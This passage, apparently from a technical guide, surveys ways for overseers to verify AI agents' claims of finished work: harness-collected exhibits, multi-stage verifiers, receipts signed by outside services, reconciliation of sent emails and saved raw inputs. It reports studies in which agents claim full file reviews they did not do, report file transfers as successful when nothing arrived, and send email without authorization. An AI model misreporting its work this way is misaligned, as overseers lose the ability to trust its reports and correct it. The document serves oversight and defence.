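where aₜ is the action at step t and sₜ₊₁ is what the tool returned immediately afterwards. For the shop, an exhibit could be the click on the switch together with the page that followed. The agent submits only step numbers, and a program retrieves the recorded actions and results, so the agent can't misquote them. An exhibit doesn't include the screen before the action. To see that the switch had been off, the owner would also need the exhibit from the previous step.

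The agent is instructed to show every decisive step, leave out the rest, and take extra actions if the run contains no good evidence. For example, the confirmation box for installing a browser extension disappears after the last click, but that doesn't prove the installation worked, so the agent should look for the extension's icon in the toolbar.

The researchers taught agents to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded. A separate model, DeepSeek-R1, acted as verifier and saw only the task, the agent's closing message and the chosen exhibits. The researchers instructed it to assume that anything not shown hadn't happened. An agent received 0.2 points for relevant exhibits and another 0.8 if the task passed at least two of three judgments. Exhibits that proved failure also counted as relevant, so an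 agent could receive the 0.2 points for showing that it had failed. The researchers penalized large sets of exhibits, and the agents came to submit about 1.5 per task.

They trained four models on 726 tasks in Android phone apps and tested them on 138 others. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed.

| Model | Before training | Trained on examples without exhibits | Trained on examples with exhibits | After reinforcement learning |
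|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.07 | 20.28 | 23.91 | 31.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.32 | 20.28 | 30.15 | 30.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.14 | 19.56 | 26.81 | 36.23 |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.12 | 22.46 | 28.98 | 34.78 |

Learning to choose exhibits may have helped the agents do the tasks, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. The examples with exhibits came from different, larger models, and the last column includes extra training. The figures also don't show how often well-chosen exhibits led the verifier to accept failed work, which an overseer would most want to know. The agents and the verifier read text descriptions of the screen, so the experiment didn't test how well a model judges pictures.

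### What is lost when the agent chooses

A genuine exhibit can still mislead. Suppose the shop's agent turns the switch on, returns to the admin page to change something else, and accidentally turns the switch off. The exhibit from the first click still shows the switch on. A verifier given only that exhibit will accept the work, and the agent may submit it in good faith because it didn't detect the second click.

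Training an agent to persuade a verifier could make this worse, since the agent is rewarded for finding evidence that looks convincing. The training also doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose its evidence thoughtfully. Early in training, the Llama model tended to submit several of its last screens. Later it settled on submitting only the last one, which is the evidence the researchers had set out to replace.

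An overseer can keep most of the convenience of agent-selected evidence by using it as a guide to the full record. To check the switch, the owner would start with the agent's selection and then search the full record for any later action on the admin page.

Asking the agent to look again is less useful, at least with small models. When a verifier in *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) rejected a model's premature claims of completion and explained why, the model declared the task done again 73.4 percent of the time. Lee and Choi also tried sampling four more proposals for the next action whenever an agent wanted to stop, and letting it stop only if all of them agreed. This helped some models finish more tasks. But one model's proposals agreed with each other 88.2 percent of the time, so they didn't use the method with that model.

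### Checking in three stages

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, give the job of finding evidence to a separate model. Their system, VAGEN, starts with the cheapest evidence and stops as soon as the verifier considers the question settled:

1. The verifier looks at the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's steps.
2. If those leave doubt, it opens earlier screenshots from the steps that seem to matter.
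3. If the images can't settle the question, it queries the system directly by running commands or by clicking through the interface itself.

One of their cases is much like the shop's switch. A user asked an agent to turn on "Do Not Disturb" on a computer running Ubuntu. The agent opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, but the panel closed, and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent reported success. The verifier found an earlier image with the switch off and none that showed it on. Images from the agent's run couldn't show whether the click had worked, so the verifier opened the panel, saw that the switch was still off, and ran commands to confirm this.

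Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with other methods on 361 desktop tasks, each attempted by a strong agent and a weak one. Every method used the same model as judge. The table shows how often each method's judgments matched human-checked labels.

| Evidence used by the judge | Runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| Screenshots from the last 15 steps | 83.7% | 86.7% |
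| Mainly direct queries of the system | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN's three stages | 92.9% | 93.4% |

An owner who relied on VAGEN would still accept some failed runs. About 6 percent of the runs it accepted from the stronger agent had failed, compared with 11.5 percent of those from the weaker agent, which failed far more often overall.

Agreement with the benchmark's own test scripts was lower, at 83.1 and 85.0 percent, partly because the scripts rejected some correct work. One script rejected a photo of Mount Hua because the agent had named it "Mount Huashan.jpg", which wasn't on the script's list. Removing the tools for querying the system lowered agreement with the scripts on the stronger agent's runs from 83.1 to 78.5 percent, while removing access to earlier screenshots lowered it to 80.5 percent.

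The design has two weaknesses that an overseer should correct. The summary in the first stage draws on the agent's own account of what it saw. Cui and colleagues strip out the agent's plans, but a false remark such as "the switch is now on" could remain and cause the check to end early. The list of actions should come from the harness instead. The verifier could also change the setting it is meant to inspect. The researchers recommend limiting its permissions, which for the shop would mean a login with read-only access to the admin page.

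### When the proof is missing

A verifier also needs a rule for inconclusive screenshots. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits the judging of a run among several model agents. One selects the decisive steps and writes down what should be visible after each. Another compares the screenshots from before and after the step and answers "success", "failure" or "uncertain". If crucial evidence is missing or out of view, its instructions require it to answer "uncertain" and describe the proof that would settle the question, much as an overseer names the missing record when a claim can't be decided.

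Two more agents review the evidence for gaps and give the final verdict. In one run, the task was to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note on a phone. The agent passed the step checks for opening the right app and file, putting the cursor at the top and typing the text. A judge that received only those results called the task complete. The reviewer then noticed that the agent hadn't saved the note and had typed "world" with a lowercase w, and the final verdict changed to failure.

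The researchers tested the system on 1,409 runs from five benchmarks, about half of them successful. Using Qwen3-VL-235B, the system matched the benchmarks' labels 88.0 percent of the time, compared with 79.6 percent when the same model saw only the last two screens. Of the runs it accepted, 92.8 percent had succeeded, but it accepted only 82.3 percent of the successful runs. Without the reviewer, those figures were 85.7 and 88.4 percent, so adding the reviewer kept out more failed runs but also rejected more successful ones. On a separate set of web tasks, the system accepted at most 54.4 percent of the successful runs.

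Requiring every selected step to pass was far too strict. The system then accepted only 5 percent of the successful runs, because agents often make mistakes and then correct them. Li and colleagues didn't test the "uncertain" rule on its own, and their training reward is either 0 or 1, so it can't represent any remaining doubt. An overseer should keep the "uncertain" verdict, because it shows where to look next.

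*SCOUT* (2026) gives its verifier nearly the opposite of *SmartSnap*'s instruction. It says that not having seen the agent act doesn't prove failure, and that the task succeeded if the final state meets the requirement, regardless of who did it. The right rule depends on the claim. The owner only needs to see the switch on to confirm that the new prices are on, but also needs evidence of the click to confirm that the agent turned them on. If the owner has seen neither, "uncertain" is the only safe answer. Recording "not done" might lead the owner to send the agent back to click the switch again, which would turn it off if the first click had worked.

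### The admin switch, step by step

For the shop's switch, the owner can have the harness collect five pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Image before the click | The switch was off | The page may belong to a test copy of the site |
| The recorded click | The agent clicked at that position | The click may have missed or had no effect |
| Image after the click | The page displays the switch as on | The server may not have saved the change |
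| Admin page opened in a fresh session | The server has saved the setting | Customers may still see old prices |
| Public product page | A visitor sees the coffee at 8.80 | Other products may have the wrong price |

A check in a fresh session provides evidence that doesn't depend on the agent. The harness starts a separate browser, logs in with credentials the agent doesn't have, and goes to an address supplied by the owner. The agent can't forge the screenshots the harness takes earlier, but it controls which page they show. Its browser may also display a change that the server never received, since many web pages redraw a switch as soon as someone clicks it. Reloading the page in the agent's browser would be weaker evidence than a fresh session, because that browser could still be on the wrong site.

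The harness should open the public page without logging in, as a customer would, and check a discounted product as well as the coffee. If the coffee still costs 8.00, the earlier evidence helps locate the fault. A switch that was still off after the click suggests the click missed. If the fresh session shows the switch on, the public page may be a stored copy, and the harness should load it again later.

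*Screenshots Are Not State* describes a similar series of checks for business software, from weakest to strongest. The system looks at the screen right after saving, then reopens the record, reads it in a separate read-only session and, where possible, queries the underlying database. Its final receipt lists the weakest check it used for any step. If it had only screen images as evidence, it labels the result "visual only", never "verified". An owner can adopt the same labels so that a picture of the switch isn't later mistaken for proof that customers saw the new prices.

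### Which actions to check

Checking every click with an image model would raise too many false alarms. If the model wrongly objects to a correct step with probability ε, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

If each check has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong check over 25 steps is 72.3 percent. If the model checks only three actions that change something, that chance falls to about 14 percent. *Screenshots Are Not State* therefore concentrates checks on actions such as saving a record or sending a form and leaves navigation unchecked.

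Even then, strict checks can stop a lot of good work. In 52 runs of hospital and insurance paperwork, agents working without the system finished 32 with an undetected error. With the system, only one run had an undetected error, but 45 were referred to a person, including 17 that were correct. The number of runs that finished correctly without help fell from 20 to six.

Checking too few pages caused some of the false alarms. In a smaller test of 24 runs, reloading a single browser tab reduced undetected errors from 70.8 to 45.8 percent of runs, but it also stopped five correct runs whose work was spread over several tabs. When the system compared entries across tabs, the share of runs that finished correctly without help rose from 20.8 to 45.8 percent. The shop's switch presents the same problem on a smaller scale. The setting is on the admin page and its effect is on the product pages, so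 the harness has to open both.

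## Messages, payments and other outside effects: records from the receiver

When an agent sends an email, makes a payment or booking, or places an order with another company, the best evidence comes from the system that received it. The owner can inspect the shop's own files, database and website, but these actions take effect in other people's systems. The owner can't open a customer's mailbox, has no snapshot of the outside systems from before the job, and usually can't restore them afterwards. Nobody can take back an email from 340 mailboxes, and money sent to the wrong account may come back only if the recipient or a bank cooperates.

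### Accepted, delivered and acted on

An outside action goes through several stages, and a different party usually sees each one. Suppose the shop's owner also asks the agent to pay the supplier's invoice.

| Stage | Email to a customer | Payment to the supplier | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The mail service takes the message for sending | The shop's bank takes the payment order | The service that the agent called |
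| Delivered | The message reaches the customer's mailbox | The money reaches the supplier's account | The recipient's mail system or bank |
| Acted on | The customer reads the new prices | The supplier marks the invoice as paid | The recipient |

The agent's tools often return only the result of the first stage. When an agent reports "340 customers notified", its only evidence may be that the mail service accepted 340 requests.

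Email has long had a standard way to report the second stage. *Delivery Status Notifications* (Moore and Vaudreuil, 2003) defines a notice that a mail system can send back about each recipient, with one of five results. "Failed" means the system has stopped trying to deliver the message, and "delayed" means it is still trying. "Delivered" means the message reached the address, though the recipient may not have read it. "Relayed" means the message went on to a system that may not report delivery, and "expanded" means it went on to several further addresses. For the third stage, *Message Disposition Notification* (Hansen and Melnikov, 2017) defines a separate notice, often called a read receipt. Many mail programs don't send read receipts, so the owner can conclude very little from a missing one.

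The customer may have received a message even if it is reported as "failed". The connection can drop after the receiving server has accepted the message but before it confirms this. The sending server then tries again, and if the second attempt fails, it may issue a "failed" notice for a message that arrived the first time. If the agent responds by resending the message, the customer will get two copies. Making a similar mistake with the supplier's invoice would mean paying it twice, so the agent should look up the first payment before making another.

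Moore and Vaudreuil also warn that anyone can forge these notices as easily as ordinary email. The owner should therefore check delivery results in the mail service's own records and not rely on notices in an inbox the agent can use.

### An email audit with three writers

Zhao and colleagues use an invented case to show how an auditor can combine records from several systems. A firm's agent summarizes documents and emails them. The firm says that a person approves every external email. The auditor tests a narrower claim, that the agent followed a policy called P-7 whenever it emailed an attachment outside the firm in March. Under P-7, each of these emails needs a grant, a recorded permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

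Three systems record the evidence. The agent logs what it sent. The authorization server, which issues grants, logs each approval. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs each delivery and calculates its own hash of the attachment.

The audit goes through five states of evidence. In the first, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any address and includes an approval step. That shows what the agent could do but not what it sent, so the claim about March is undecidable. Each of the other four states concerns one email:

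| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email 19 | Names a grant | A person approved that grant for the same recipient and file | Delivery to that recipient, with the same file | Met the policy |
| Email 23 | A confirmation in the chat window, but no grant | Complete for the period, with no matching grant | Delivery to an outside address, with the same file | Broke the policy |
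| Email 31 | No grant, and no identifier for matching it to other records | Lost for that hour | Cannot show whether anyone approved it | Undecidable |
| An extra email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account | Undecidable |

For email 19, the server recorded the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later. These records support the claim that this email met the policy, but supporting the claim about all of March requires the same match for every delivery.

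Email 23 is enough to contradict the March claim because the server's log is complete for that period. Email 31 can't be decided either way because its grant may have been in the lost part of the log. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

No grant covers the extra email, the one missing from the sealed log, but the agent may not have sent it. If the gateway also recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell whether the agent sent this one.

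### Why a click in the chat window is not an authorization

Email 23 did leave a record that resembles approval. The agent's chat window logged a confirmation under the account of a user named Alvarez, who may really have clicked and wanted the email sent. But the agent's own software wrote that record, and it contains only a name and a time, not the recipient or file being approved. Zhao and colleagues prove that if only the agent's side records approvals, no sound rule can find that a person approved every action, because the records could be identical if nobody had.

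*AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, takes the same position. Under the draft, an agent must not treat a confirmation in its own interface as sufficient authorization. Instead, the authorization server can notify the person on their phone, where they approve or refuse the request in a separate app. The agent never handles the person's login details, and the server has its own record of the decision. According to the draft, confirmations in the middle of a task may need more design work.

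An approval also has to cover the details that matter. The draft describes a token, a short-lived digital permission, that is valid only for one transaction with its stated details. An agent approved to pay the supplier 500 couldn't use the token to pay 5,000. Zhao and colleagues point out that the draft's minimum list of log entries omits such details. It includes the action requested but not, for example, the recipient of an email.

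Toraman (2026), in *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts*, warns that a receipt naming an approver doesn't show that the person approved anything. The party that issued the receipt could have entered the name of someone who never saw the request, and the receipt's signature would still be valid. A decision signed with the approver's own key is much better evidence, but it still can't show that the person read or understood the request.

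Zhao and colleagues warn that asking for a click before every email may teach people to approve automatically. The low refusal rate in Anthropic's permission experiment gives that worry some support. Zhao and colleagues prefer one approval for a defined batch. The shop's owner could approve the list of 340 customers and the exact text of the email together, and an auditor could then compare every message with that approval.

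### Receipts that the receiving service signs

In the email audit, all three systems belong to the same firm, so an outsider may still distrust their records. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (May 2026) proposes that the outside service write the record instead. The design, called Sello, is meant for owners whose agents run on someone else's computers.

Sello uses a pair of keys that belongs to the owner. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. For an email sent through a mail service, it would work as follows:

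1. The agent receives an authorization token, a signed digital permission that also contains the owner's public key.
2. The agent calls the mail service and presents the token. The service checks the signature on it, which would no longer be valid if the agent had substituted a different key.
3. The service sends the email or refuses, then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
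4. The service encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key and signs the encrypted version with its own private key.
5. The service publishes the signed receipt in a public log, labeled with a hash of the token. Independent witnesses countersign the state of the log, so its operator can't quietly change old entries.
6. The owner calculates the hash of the token and searches the log for it. For each receipt found, the owner checks the log's proof and the service's signature, then decrypts the contents.

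The agent and the company running it never hold the service's signing key, so they can't forge a receipt. The service can encrypt the receipt and publish it without revealing its contents, although anyone can see which service signed it. The receipt contains only hashes, so the owner needs a separate copy of the email to check its text.

Sello differs from most similar schemes in who signs the receipts. In Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent's tools signs them. This exposes invented tool calls, because the model can't use the signing key, but it doesn't protect the owner if the company running the software is dishonest.

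Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, a service took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt. At the measured speed, an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. The tests used a simulated log, so they didn't include the time to send receipts over a network. Figuera's security argument is also informal.

The greatest obstacle is that services have to take part. Figuera writes that no services issue receipts in 2026 and that they currently have no reason to. Laws could require receipts, or payment systems could make them a condition of payment. Until then, the shop's owner can download the mail service's ordinary account records, which also come from the receiver but usually lack a signature that a third party could check.

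A service could also collude with the company running the agent and sign a false receipt. If an action normally involves several services, the owner can check whether the others issued matching receipts, which makes collusion harder but doesn't rule it out. And if the agent acts through a service that doesn't issue receipts, the owner will see the same empty log as if the agent had done nothing.

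Even if every service took part, the search in step 6 might not find every receipt. Sello's first version can prove that a receipt is in the log, but not that a search returned every match. An owner who needs a complete list would have to download the whole log or have services publish each receipt in several logs. Each receipt also covers only what happened at the service. A receipt from the mail service would show that it accepted an email, but the owner would need a later record to know whether the email arrived.

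### The standards are still drafts

Organizations can exchange receipts more easily if they agree on a format, but the standards for agents' actions are still drafts. The main exception is *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), which the IETF published as a proposed standard in June 2026. It covers publishing signed statements in a log that others can check, but it is more general and doesn't specify what a receipt for an agent's action should contain.

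In late November, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 39 related drafts that individuals had submitted and the working group hadn't adopted. Many were about agents' actions and approvals. One, on payments by agents, had become a notice that work on it had stopped. Another working group adopted the text of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (*AI-Auth*; Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), but the version that replaced it is also a draft.

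The drafts also disagree about who should sign. In Msebenzi's *The evidence.\* Family* (2026), the company that runs the agent signs the record. Msebenzi says this signature can reveal changes made after signing, but not whether the record was already false when signed. Toraman's draft warns against assuming that two signatures come from two independent parties, because one organization can hold both keys or register one key under two names. An overseer should find out who controls each key before counting two receipts as separate evidence.

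### Completion that the agent cannot declare

Receipts record single actions, but an overseer often needs to know whether several outside systems have reached the right state. Zhang, Huang and Qiu built EvidenceNet, published in September 2026, for networks in which each agent controls one router and can't see the rest. Before the job, someone lists the observations that would show success, including which router each must come from. After the agents finish, a program called the broker has these observations collected and records the source, the exact query, the full output and a counter that goes up with every change to the network. The agents can't write or alter these records.

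The job counts as complete only if every observation exists, comes from the right router, is newer than the last change and passes its test. This procedure matched the separate evaluator's verdict on all 45 recorded command sequences and rejected observations from before a fault. Zhang, Huang and Qiu also prepared 18 sets of observations that looked right but came from the wrong router or contained a substituted record. A checker that read only the content accepted all 18, and EvidenceNet rejected them all.

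EvidenceNet also has a language model review the evidence, but this step showed no benefit in the experiments. The researchers made 24 altered sets of evidence with defects that the fixed rules didn't cover, such as a monitoring summary presented as a router's raw output. Two models, each asked three times about every set, accepted all 24, while a simple program written for those defects rejected them all. When an overseer knows exactly what could be wrong with a record, a fixed rule is a better check than a model's review.

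The system assumes that the routers and the broker are honest, and it can't detect a change made by a route it doesn't control. The tests also used small simulated networks. The results are good evidence that checking a record's source and age matters, but they don't show that the method would stop an attacker who controlled a router.

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, November 2026) adds a deadline. The agents in the study used a live data service whose storage sites are run by separate operators. In one task, an agent had to copy a file to a particular site and confirm its arrival. The researchers specified beforehand that the site must hold the right number of bytes within 30 seconds. A separate program with read-only access then checked the site every three seconds, and the agent couldn't see or influence its results.

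Seven models made eight attempts each, for 56 in total. The file arrived in time in 33 attempts and not in the other 23. The table shows how four simpler ways of judging completion would have classified these attempts.

| What decides completion | Accepted, of the 23 that missed the deadline | Not accepted, of the 33 that met it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 |
| No failed call or health alarm | 14 | 1 |
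| A language model reading the transcript | 0 | 20 |
| One look at the site when the agent reports | 1 | 0 |

In 20 of the 21 false reports, the agent had looked at something before claiming success. Five times it took the successful submission of the transfer job as proof that the data had arrived, while the site still held zero bytes. Six times it found nothing at the site and reported success anyway.

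A single check worked well here, but in a second task, where agents had to delete a file from every site, it passed nine of the 16 attempts that missed the deadline. The right time to check depends on how changes spread through the service, so one successful check isn't a good reason for an overseer to stop observing early.

The researchers then let the separate program decide when a copying job was complete. If an attempt failed, the system waited longer or called the agent again, but it kept the first failure on record. They did 112 runs, half of them with an added delay that made the deadline impossible to meet at first. The system accepted 109 runs, 82 of them after more time or another attempt. Later observations contradicted none of the 109, and the system labeled the other three "unverified". The extra checks and attempts raised model charges by 5 to 17 percent for the two models whose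 costs the researchers could measure.

Telling the agents exactly what the program would check also helped them do the work. In a separate comparison, missed deadlines fell from 23 to eight of 56. But the agents reported six of those eight as complete, so even with better instructions, their reports couldn't replace the outside check.

The study covers one service and two tasks. A file with the right number of bytes can still have the wrong contents, and the method requires access to the receiving system. The shop's owner can similarly specify what the mail service's delivery records must show by 19:00, but can't check whether a customer has read an email.

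### Reconciling the 340 emails

To check the shop's emails, the owner compares the list of 340 customers they approved with the mail service's list of sent messages, looking for customers who were missed and messages that went to anyone else. The approved list is saved before the job starts, somewhere the agent can't change it, and the owner downloads the sent list directly from the mail service. The check works only if the agent can't send email except through that service. The agent should also have its own login, so that nobody else's messages appear under its name.

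Suppose the service's list contains 340 messages, exactly as the agent reported. The owner's program pairs each customer with one message that has the right address and the approved text. It finds 338 pairs, with two customers and two messages left over:

| Direction | Left over | What the owner checks next |
|---|---|---|
| From the customer list to the mail service | A customer with no message | The trace has no attempt to send one, so the agent skipped this customer |
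| From the customer list to the mail service | Another customer with no message | The trace has an attempt that timed out, so the owner asks the service about it before resending |
| From the mail service to the customer list | A second copy to a customer who already has one | The trace may show that the agent retried after an unclear response |
| From the mail service to the customer list | A message to a former customer | The address is outside the approved list, so the agent had no authorization to send it |

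As with the 118 prices, the totals matched despite the errors. Checking only from the customer list would have missed both extra messages, and checking only from the mail service would have missed both customers who received nothing. The program must also match each message only once, because checking only whether each address appears on the other list would miss the second copy.

The owner can then look up what happened to the 338 paired messages. If the service records 331 as delivered, five as failed and two as delayed, the evidence supports the claim that 331 customers on the list received the approved email. It contradicts the agent's claim that it emailed all 340.

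The comparison comes too late to stop the message to the former customer. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the gateway check for a grant before delivering an email. For the next mailing, the owner could have the mail service refuse any address that isn't on the approved list.

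## Reading, searching and analysing: saved raw inputs

Reading is hard to prove because diffs and snapshots look the same whether an agent read every line of a file or never opened it. Searching and analysing are just as hard because they often produce only the agent's answer. If an agent reports that it checked 200 documents and found no problems, nothing in those documents shows whether it read them.

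The evidence has to be the material that reached the agent, and the harness can save it at three points:

| Saved record | For the supplier's price list | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| The source, with its origin, time of arrival and hash | The file as the supplier sent it | What there was to read |
| The result of each tool call | The rows that the file reader returned | What the agent's tools retrieved |
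| The request sent to the model | The rows included in that request | What the model received |

The three records can differ. A file reader may stop after 100 rows, and a harness may shorten a long result before passing it to the model. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, studied notes that coding agents receive from a memory store, and recorded each request on its way to the model. They marked a note as "full" if all of it was in the request, "clipped" if only the beginning was, and "unknown" if they couldn't establish either from the recording. An overseer can label files the same way.

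### How often agents skip files

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench (September 2026) to measure how often agents skip files they are supposed to review, and whether they admit it. They gave twelve models five tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a review of server configurations, a decision on whether to release a payments program, a review of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan based on 519 documents from a software team. Each of the eight proprietary models can take in all the files for any one task at once. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

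The coverage test was lenient, because a file counted as touched if the agent received just one line unique to it. In the security audit, an agent could pass by receiving the right 100 of 2,253 lines. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9 percent).

The prompts asked agents to describe the scope of their review. For each incomplete run, a language model compared that description with the list of untouched files. The researchers also planted one to four defects in each set of files to see what the agents missed.

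| What the agent did | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | n/a | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. Together they made up 80.4 percent of the incomplete runs. The share ranged from 59.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. When the researchers had the judge repeat each verdict eight times, it gave the same answer every time in 91 percent of cases.

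In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 reported reading all 240 proofs in full after receiving text from only one. Other reports were true but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136 of them. Claude Opus 5 reported its partial review honestly, telling the user that it had read 74 proofs line by line and that the main gap was 113 unread proofs in one folder.

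Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. The false claim didn't cause the misses, since agents that admitted a gap missed even more. Many of those admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were especially hard to find. But admitting a gap lets the user ask for more work, which they have no reason to do if they believe the review was complete.

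Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8 percent received less than half of the lines. An overseer who needs a thorough review should therefore ask for the share of lines delivered from each file.

These rates probably don't apply to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thoroughness because simpler sets of files didn't reliably lead agents to overclaim. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. An agent can sensibly skip files when a search is enough, but reporting that search as a full reading is an error.

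### Subagents and instructions to read carefully

Some agents can start other agents, called subagents, and give each one part of the reading. To test whether this helps, Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
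| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, of the incomplete reviews | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |

Requiring subagents improved the reviews and reduced the number of misleading reports. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent was less likely to report this. The main agent may have accepted subagents' claims that they had finished. Checking the subagents' work requires the harness to save what each one received as well as the summary it sent back.

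Telling an agent how to read may not help much. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told agents to open each file individually, without using scripts or other agents. None of the six models tested did so in any of 60 sessions, although Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction all ten times. Nine people who saw only the agents' written replies couldn't identify any of 15 sessions in which an agent had complied. Compliance rose from 0 to 75 percent when Shin removed the tools that let agents delegate the reading. These are older models, and an agent that opens files in a batch may still receive all the text. But if the method matters, removing the tools that let an agent avoid it is safer than relying on the agent's agreement.

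### Delivered text and understood text

Agents in OverclaimBench reported a planted defect 83.2 percent of the time when they had received every line needed to identify it, and 1.8 percent of the time when they hadn't received all of those lines.

To examine some of the misses, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In some runs, the model approved it and restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change. It may have recognized a familiar argument and filled in the usual step. The saved input would show that the model received the whole proof, but not that it checked the proof.

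Xu and colleagues found a similar gap in 8,000 software repair runs. According to a language model that judged each run, 51 to 80 percent of the relevant notes went unused, depending on the memory system. The agent may still have read notes it didn't use. In two of the three systems, most deliveries of notes repeated something the agent could still see, so it may not have needed them.

Saved inputs can still help explain a wrong answer. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about invented financial documents. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents in the folder and three times with many others mixed in. All six were less accurate with the extra documents, by 4 to 18 percentage points. A limit on searches may explain some of that drop, since one model used up its allowance and had to answer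 anyway in 55 percent of the runs with extra documents. Sánchez also found that some of the study's conclusions depended on how the grading program matched answers.

As Sánchez points out, a wrong answer alone doesn't show what failed. The agent may not have found the document, may not have received the right passage, or may have misread it. If the shop's agent gives the wrong price for coffee, the owner can look for the coffee row in the saved request. If the row is missing, the search or the file reader needs fixing; otherwise, the agent misread or misreported the price.

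### Planted defects as a second kind of evidence

A planted defect is an error that the overseer hides in the material before the agent reads it. If the agent finds the error, that is good evidence that it received the relevant text and also recognized the problem, which a record of delivery can't show.

Suppose an agent reads a fraction q of the material and finds each defect with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that it finds all k defects is

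P(all found) = qᵏ

For q = 0.7 and k = 4, this is 0.7⁴, or 0.24, so an agent that skipped 30 percent of the material would still find all four defects about one time in four. An agent that read everything would always find them under this assumption, so finding all four is about 4.2 times as likely after a complete reading. Finding every defect is therefore useful evidence of a complete reading, but partial readers sometimes do too. In one of the proof reviews, GPT-5.6-sol received 57 percent of the lines and reported all three defects.

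The assumption fails if agents overlook defects in text they have read. At the rates from OverclaimBench, an agent that reads 70 percent of the material would find each defect with probability 0.7 × 0.832 + 0.3 × 0.018, or 0.59, and all four with probability 0.12. An agent that reads everything would find all four with probability 0.832⁴, or 0.48, which is about four times as high. But it would still miss at least one defect about half the time, so a miss is weak evidence that the agent skipped something.

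It also fails if agents don't read at random or if the defects are close together. An agent that opens payment code first will find defects there more often than q suggests. If all four defects are in one short file, the agent will probably receive all of them or none, so the chance of finding all four will be nearer 0.7 than 0.24. The overseer should therefore spread the defects across the material, including files that look unimportant.

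Each defect needs testing before use. Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model reported each defect when given only the relevant files, and stopped reporting it once they removed it. When a defect depended on several files, they also confirmed that no smaller group of those files revealed it. They don't publish their files, because future models could learn the defects from them.

Planted defects are most useful for reading that no simple program can check. Suppose 100 customers reply to the shop's email and the owner asks the agent to find every complaint. The owner could give the agent a copy of the replies with four invented complaints added. Someone would have to remove the invented complaints from the agent's results before anyone acted on the results.

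### Recomputing an answer from saved inputs

An overseer can often recompute prices, counts and dates from the saved inputs, without having to judge how carefully the agent read. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) makes this a condition for finishing a job. Its method, Evidence-Carrying Termination, uses three documents. In the example below, the supplier sent a corrected price list on 3 November, and the owner wants to know how much the price of coffee changed.

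| Document | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The overseer, before the job | Report the change in coffee's listed price between 1 and 3 November, by subtraction |
| Ledger | The harness, during the job | Coffee was 8.80 in the first list and 8.60 in the second |
| Certificate | The agent, when it wants to stop | The change is −0.20, with references to both ledger entries and the subtraction |

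A program then performs these checks:

1. It uses hashes to confirm that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger.
2. It confirms that the certificate contains every answer the contract requires.
3. It looks up each cited ledger entry and confirms that the tool call succeeded and concerned the right product and date.
4. It confirms that the contract permits the calculation, then repeats it and compares the result with the agent's answer.

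If any check fails, the program gives the reason and the agent has to continue.

Liu tested the method on 36 tasks with invented data. Each task had one supported ending and eight faulty ones, such as an ending with a missing answer, a wrong date or an altered value. The program accepted all 36 supported endings and none of the 288 faulty ones. A stopping check taken from existing agent software accepted 252 of the faulty endings. A language model that read the whole trace accepted 56 of the faulty endings and failed to accept 18 of the 36 supported ones.

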